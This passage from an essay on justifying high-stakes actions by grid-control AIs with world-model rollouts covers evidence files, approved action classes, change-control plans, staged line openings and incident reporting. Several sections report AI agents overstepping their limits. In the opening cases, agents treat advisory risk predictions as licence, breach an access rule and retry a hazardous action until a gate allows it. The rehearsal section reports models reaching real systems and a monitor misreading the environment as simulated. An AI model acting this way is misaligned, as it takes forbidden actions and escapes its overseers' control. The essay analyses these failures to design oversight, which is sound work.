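Zhao and colleagues found agents making the same inference even when the prediction was only advice. One agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The model predicted zero risk, the agent cited this as a reason to file, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In another case, the feedback gave zero risk but also included an instruction to come up with a safer action. The agent called the feedback "essentially clean" and went ahead with its original plan.

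In a third case, an actual gate blocked a household robot from pouring water beside a live power strip and advised switching the strip off first. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the robot proposed pouring again. The hazard was unchanged, but the predicted risk was now 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The task failed its safety check. These are selected cases, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

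People do this too. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues reported that people who read mammograms with computer prompts missed more of the cancers that the computer had failed to mark than people who read them without prompts. On the grid, the effect could cancel the filter's benefit. Suppose the engineer's own checks catch 80 percent of dangerous openings, so 20 percent get through. A filter that independently catches half of those reduces this to 10 percent. But if the engineer relaxes and catches only 50 percent, 25 percent get through, more than with no filter. The filter reduces the total only if the engineer still catches more than 60 percent.

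One reply is that the operator can record a pass as no evidence. The filter would output "stop" or "no finding", never "safe", and the engineer's written reasons for opening the line would have to be sufficient without the filter's result. The corridor robot already worked this way, since a clean simulation did not change a movement's score.

Strictly speaking, the record would be wrong, because a pass from a filter that catches half of the dangerous openings is some evidence. In the storm example, it lowered the risk from 1 to 0.53 percent. If the risk of leaving the line in service is between 0.43 and 0.9 percent, an engineer who ignores the pass would refuse an opening that was worth making. That error seems acceptable when nobody knows the filter's miss rate for storms. If the filter can't represent storm damage at all, its pass is no evidence of safety.

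A rule about records also doesn't guarantee that engineers stay careful. The operator can test this by occasionally inserting dangerous requests that the filter is known to miss, and comparing how many the engineers catch with and without the filter running. If they catch fewer with it running, they have come to treat "no finding" as "safe", whatever is written on the form.

The licence can also come much earlier, when the operator decides what the AI may ask for. Suppose the operator had always banned storm openings but now allows requests for them because a filter will check each one. This can go wrong even if no engineer misreads a pass. Storm openings are now permitted when the filter raises no warning, so the operator needs evidence that it catches more than nine in ten dangerous ones. A record of useful warnings in calm weather does not provide that evidence.

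## What a case for one high-stakes action would contain

Before a grid operator lets an AI request storm openings, someone has to decide what a sufficient case for an opening would contain. The operator can borrow steps that regulators already use, but only by analogy, because as of December 2026 no regulator seems to have issued rules for an AI that justifies a single action with its own rollouts.

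*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that existing AI policy does not fully cover world models and that no benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging one for safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) proposes principles that would require real-world validation before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, but these principles have no legal force.

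Vehicle regulators have gone furthest, but they are still at an early stage with AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October Japan proposed a plan for driving systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision, starting with identifying the issues. In the United States, NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, including advanced testing methods.

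### The file for opening one line

The table applies the regulators' steps to the current request, which has 10,000 clean rollouts, four earlier openings in calm weather and no power-flow study.

| What the step asks for | What the AI's rollouts can supply | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest: one precise question about the real grid | Nothing | The operator's wording, such as whether opening this line will lead to a blackout within twelve hours in the worst plausible weather |
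| Context of use: the model's role, and any other evidence | The model's inputs, outputs and horizon | A list of the other evidence that will count, which is empty here |
| Model risk: influence and consequence | Nothing, because clean rollouts cannot lower either rating | The engineer's ratings, both high |
| Verification: software that does what its developers intended | Repeatable runs, and a power balance at every step | Tests of the training code on artificial records with known equations |
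| Validation: agreement with observations the model did not learn from | Predictions to compare | Measurements from openings in strong wind |
| Envelope: proof that the request is within the conditions where the model works | A disagreement score, which can miss unfamiliar conditions | A search of the switching records for comparable openings |
| Independence: evidence that the applicant could not select or bias | Nothing | A program under the operator's control to run the rollouts, and an engineer with a different model |
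| Adequacy: a judgement that the evidence is enough for this use at this risk | Nothing | A decision by someone other than the developer, against goals set before the results |

The engineer can settle the question, the context of use and the model risk in a few minutes. The high risk grade isn't itself a failure, but it raises the standard for everything below it. The request then runs into trouble:

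| Step | Result | Would more computing mend it? | Would more real data? | Would a different assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Incomplete | Partly, through runs at higher precision | No | Partly, by testing the training code |
| Validation | Fails | No | Yes, with openings in strong wind | No |
| Envelope | Fails | No | Yes, with the same openings | No, only confirm the failure |
| Independence | Fails | No | No | Yes |
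| Adequacy | Fails | No | Only with a different assessor too | Only with more real data too |

More computing is the only one of these remedies that the AI could provide by itself before the storm, and it does not fix any of the four failures.

The engineer's other option, described earlier, is a power-flow study that would justify the opening by itself. The file would then need much less evidence about the world model.

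An AI needs a record of storm openings before it can ask for one, but it can build that record from lines that operators sometimes open in storms for other reasons. Each time, the AI can predict the result without influencing the decision, and the operator can store the prediction before the switch moves. The record will grow slowly and cover only openings that people were already willing to make.

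### A method approved over months, an action decided in seconds

Regulators approve products and methods, usually over months. The FDA reviews the design of an implant, not each operation in which a surgeon uses one. The duty engineer needs a verdict on one action within hours, and an AI responding to a line that has just tripped might need one in ten seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read a credibility report.

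The operator and its regulator can instead approve the method of rehearsal beforehand for a class of actions. A simple program then checks, at the moment of decision, that the proposed action belongs to that class. Driverless cars already work roughly like this, because an authority approves the driving system rather than each lane change. The FDA has a pathway for "medical device development tools", which can include simulations that produce safety evidence for many different devices.

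For the grid, the class might be opening one of 30 named lines for up to two hours, in winds up to 50 km/h, with all other lines in service and the neighbouring ones below 70 percent of their ratings. A program can check these conditions from measurements in less than a second. The storm request would fail because the wind is too strong and the line would be open for more than two hours.

The criteria for the class must not depend on the world model. If the class included any opening after which the model predicts no overload, the model's own predictions would determine when the model is trusted.

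An assessor also has to test the class as a whole. Under the European Commission's rules, the pass-or-fail criteria must be usable for every safety-relevant combination of conditions that the approval covers, including untested ones. For the grid, an assessor would want many cases near the edges of the class, such as winds of 48 km/h. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* similarly recommends testing rare but consequential scenarios as well as average performance.

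In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with three of the brief's authors, Amy Zegart suggests that the US standards agency NIST could develop the evaluation methods and that the agency for each sector could define the relevant operating conditions. An energy agency would then help decide how wide the class is.

A wider class makes evidence easier to collect. By the rule of three, the operator needs 3,000 openings without a blackout to show that the average risk in the class is below 0.1 percent. At 50 openings a year, that takes 60 years. Twenty operators using the same method could do it in three years if their grids are similar enough to combine the results. They would also have to agree on who is responsible when the shared method fails. The United Kingdom has raised the same problem for cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Approving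 a driving system separately from the vehicle would avoid repeated assessments but could leave legal responsibility unclear.

A low average risk doesn't make each action in the class safe, particularly when an AI chooses the action. Suppose the class contains 1,000 possible openings, of which 990 carry no risk and ten carry a 10 percent risk of a blackout. The average risk is 0.1 percent. If the AI's search tends to select openings whose risk the model underestimates, the AI might propose one of those ten half the time. The average risk of its proposals would then be 5 percent, fifty times the class average. The record supporting the approval therefore has to consist of openings the AI chose or would have chosen, rather than ones that cautious engineers picked.

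### An opening nobody foresaw

Suppose a fire disables a substation during the storm. The AI proposes opening two lines at once and splitting a second substation in two, which nobody considered when defining the class. The program rejects the proposal because the class allows opening only one line.

The check has worked, but the grid is still failing and the operator has no approved way to use the AI's rehearsal. An unusual plan may be most valuable in this kind of emergency. The operator could let a second AI judge whether the plan is similar enough to the approved class, but that judgement would also need validation on emergencies that nobody has seen.

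A better response is to have an approved fallback that doesn't depend on the world model. In the EU's vehicle rules, this is the "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stable stop. A power grid cannot stop, but operators can disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest.

Suppose this would cut off 50,000 households for two hours, a loss of 100,000 household-hours. A regional blackout would cut off three million households for ten hours, a loss of 30 million. If the deliberate cut reliably prevents the blackout, the AI's plan is better only if its own risk of a blackout is below:

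100,000 / 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33 percent

With the earlier guesses about the world model, clean rollouts could not bring the risk below about 1 percent, so the operator should cut off the 50,000 households. If the cut would probably fail to save the grid, the untested plan could be the better choice. The operator would then be taking a gamble, and should record it as one so that no one later takes a good outcome as proof that the class was too narrow.

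An unforeseen circumstance is harder to catch than an unforeseen action. Suppose the AI proposes one listed line in light wind, but a new battery plant started up nearby last week. The proposal meets every criterion, so the program approves it, even though the model has no data on the plant. Oefinger and colleagues note that no general methods yet exist for reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs. A grid operator can partly make up for this by suspending the approval for any line near new or altered equipment until someone has checked it, but this works only if someone reports the change.

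### When the model changes

Retraining replaces the model that the assessor tested, so strictly the earlier validation no longer applies, even if the developers changed only the data. It still provides some evidence about how well their training method works, but the new version could be better on most days and worse in high wind.

Retraining the model on the 20 storm openings used for validation turns them into calibration data, so they can no longer serve as an independent test. Testing repeatedly on the same openings also weakens them as evidence. In the earlier example, a faulty model had about a 1 percent chance of predicting all 20 correctly. If the developers try 30 faulty versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 29 percent.

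For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a way to avoid a full review of every update. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The agency reviews this plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. According to Healthcare Dive, every change has to be consistent with the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use. In the text of the guidance, the FDA divides the protocol for changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A plan for the grid AI could follow the same outline:

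| Part of the plan | Possible content for the grid AI |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Monthly retraining on new operating records, with the same inputs and the same class of actions |
| Data management | A locked set of past openings that never enters the training data |
| Retraining | A fixed procedure, and a limit on how many versions may take the final test |
| Performance evaluation | No more errors than the old version in any band of wind speed, and correct predictions for past switching accidents |
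| Update procedures | A month in which the new version only makes predictions, and a quick way to restore the old one |
| Impact assessment | What happens if the new version is worse in a way the tests miss |

Extending the class to storms would fall outside this plan and need a new approval. The plan would keep a well-tested model up to date, but it cannot supply validation that the original model lacked. The AI that asked to open the line in the storm does not yet have a well-tested model.

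GlobalAutoRegs describes a looser approach for cars, a Dutch proposal from October 2026 for an "AI management system". Regulators would oversee how a company handles data, development, testing and changes, but would not re-approve updated models. This is practical for companies that update often. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a model that is wrong about storms, so for the grid an outside party should hold the locked test.

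Engineers also need repeatable simulations to compare two versions. In *Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai describe testing a self-driving golf cart in a simulator that processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute and whose timing varied from run to run. When they repeated a test after changing the system, they couldn't assume that the change had caused any difference in the result. If the grid AI's developers save starting states and random seeds, they can at least put both versions through the same simulated storm.

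Because the grid can change while the model stays the same, the plan also needs an expiry date and a list of grid changes that trigger a new test.

### Opening the line in steps

Even with a good file, the operator doesn't have to take the full action at once. Suppose the line carries 300 megawatts, and its neighbour carries 140 and is rated for 300. The model predicts that the neighbour will pick up 40 percent of the line's flow, which would bring it to 260 megawatts.

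Operators can first shift generation between power plants until the line carries only 100 megawatts, and then open it. If the model is right, the neighbour's flow will rise by 40 megawatts. If it rises by 60, then 60 percent of the line's flow moves to the neighbour, and opening the line at full load would have put 320 megawatts on it. The operators close the line again, having found the error while the neighbour was still well below its limit. This calculation works because the share stays roughly constant while voltages are normal and nothing else trips.

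A smaller step can also introduce new errors. Ryan and colleagues had to scale down the distances in an indoor test of the golf cart because the room was too small. The cart's distance sensors had been fairly accurate at the original distances, but their readings varied widely at the shorter ones. Like the ten-minute trial suggested earlier, the reduced opening also provides little evidence about what the storm will do.

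The operator also has to check that the step is reversible. In September 2003, a line in Switzerland tripped after touching a tree, and operators could not reconnect it because the voltages at its two ends had moved too far out of step. Other lines then failed, and nearly all of Italy lost power. The file should state under what conditions operators can reconnect the line, and who checks those conditions before they disconnect it.

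Once the line is open, the operator can compare each five-minute reading with the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts a range that should contain the real value 95 percent of the time, and any reading outside it triggers an alarm. Even if the ranges are correct, 144 readings will produce about seven false alarms, and people will soon ignore them. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent for the whole night, the range has to extend about 3.6 standard deviations each way, if the errors are independent and normal. With a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, the alarm would go off only when the prediction was wrong by more than about 36 megawatts.

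That is too insensitive to detect a steady error of 20 megawatts, but an hourly average would reveal it clearly, because the average of 12 independent readings has a standard deviation of 10/√12, or about 2.9 megawatts. The operator can use both alarms, but also needs much faster instruments to detect power swings that last seconds.

An alarm is useful only if there is time to act on it. In the earlier example of the warming wire, an overloaded line reached its 70°C limit after about 11 minutes. If readings come every five minutes, people take three minutes to decide, and closing the line takes two, detecting and responding to the overload could take ten of those 11 minutes. A reading every 30 seconds would leave more than five minutes.

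The fallback also needs a real test. The European Commission lets assessors introduce faults, or bring a vehicle to the limits of its operating range, to check that it starts and completes the minimal risk manoeuvre. A grid operator could practise closing the line in calm weather, both with the usual communication link on and with it switched off.

### Keeping rehearsal away from the switches

An AI that both rehearses actions and takes them for real could mistake one for the other. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real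 internet.

Anthropic also ran newer monitoring tools on the transcripts. One kind would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. These were security exercises rather than rollouts in a world model, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents still show why an operator shouldn't rely on what the AI was told, or on what it appears to believe, to keep a rehearsal harmless. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

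On the grid, the computer that runs the rollouts should receive readings over a one-way link and have no connection to the switches. A separate program should hold the credentials for real commands and accept only commands that the engineer has approved. Opening a switch in simulation then could not move a real one, whatever the AI believed about it.

Simulated data can also leak into the real records. If someone stored the 10,000 rollouts in the operating archive without a label, the next model would train on 10,004 openings of this line, of which only four happened. It would learn the old model's mistakes as facts, and a search of the archive would find thousands of successful storm openings. Every record therefore needs a permanent label showing its origin.

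The record of a real opening should also let someone reconstruct the decision. Stanford Law School proposes a time-stamped log that links a system's observations, the state it inferred and the action it took. The log would also include the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer and any human intervention. This would let investigators tell whether the model started from a wrong estimate of the grid's state or made a bad prediction from a correct one.

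### Reporting afterwards

Under the EU's vehicle rules, manufacturers must report safety-critical events, such as a collision that injures someone, without delay, and certain other problems that need a remedy within a month. Each year they must also send the approval authority a summary showing that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before its launch.

The monthly category includes operation outside the approved conditions and failures to reach a safe stop. A grid rule should include both. The operator should have to report an opening outside the class even if nobody lost power, because one that ends well can easily be mistaken for a success.

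Blackouts are too rare for a yearly report of them to show whether the model is getting worse. For cars, the European Commission has suggested also tracking warning signs such as near misses and short following distances. According to GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested such indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

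The grid's equivalents could include minutes of overload, failed attempts to close a line, and the gap between predicted and measured flows. The operator should report these for every opening, including the uneventful ones. A report that listed only blackouts would be blank in most years, whether or not the model was good.
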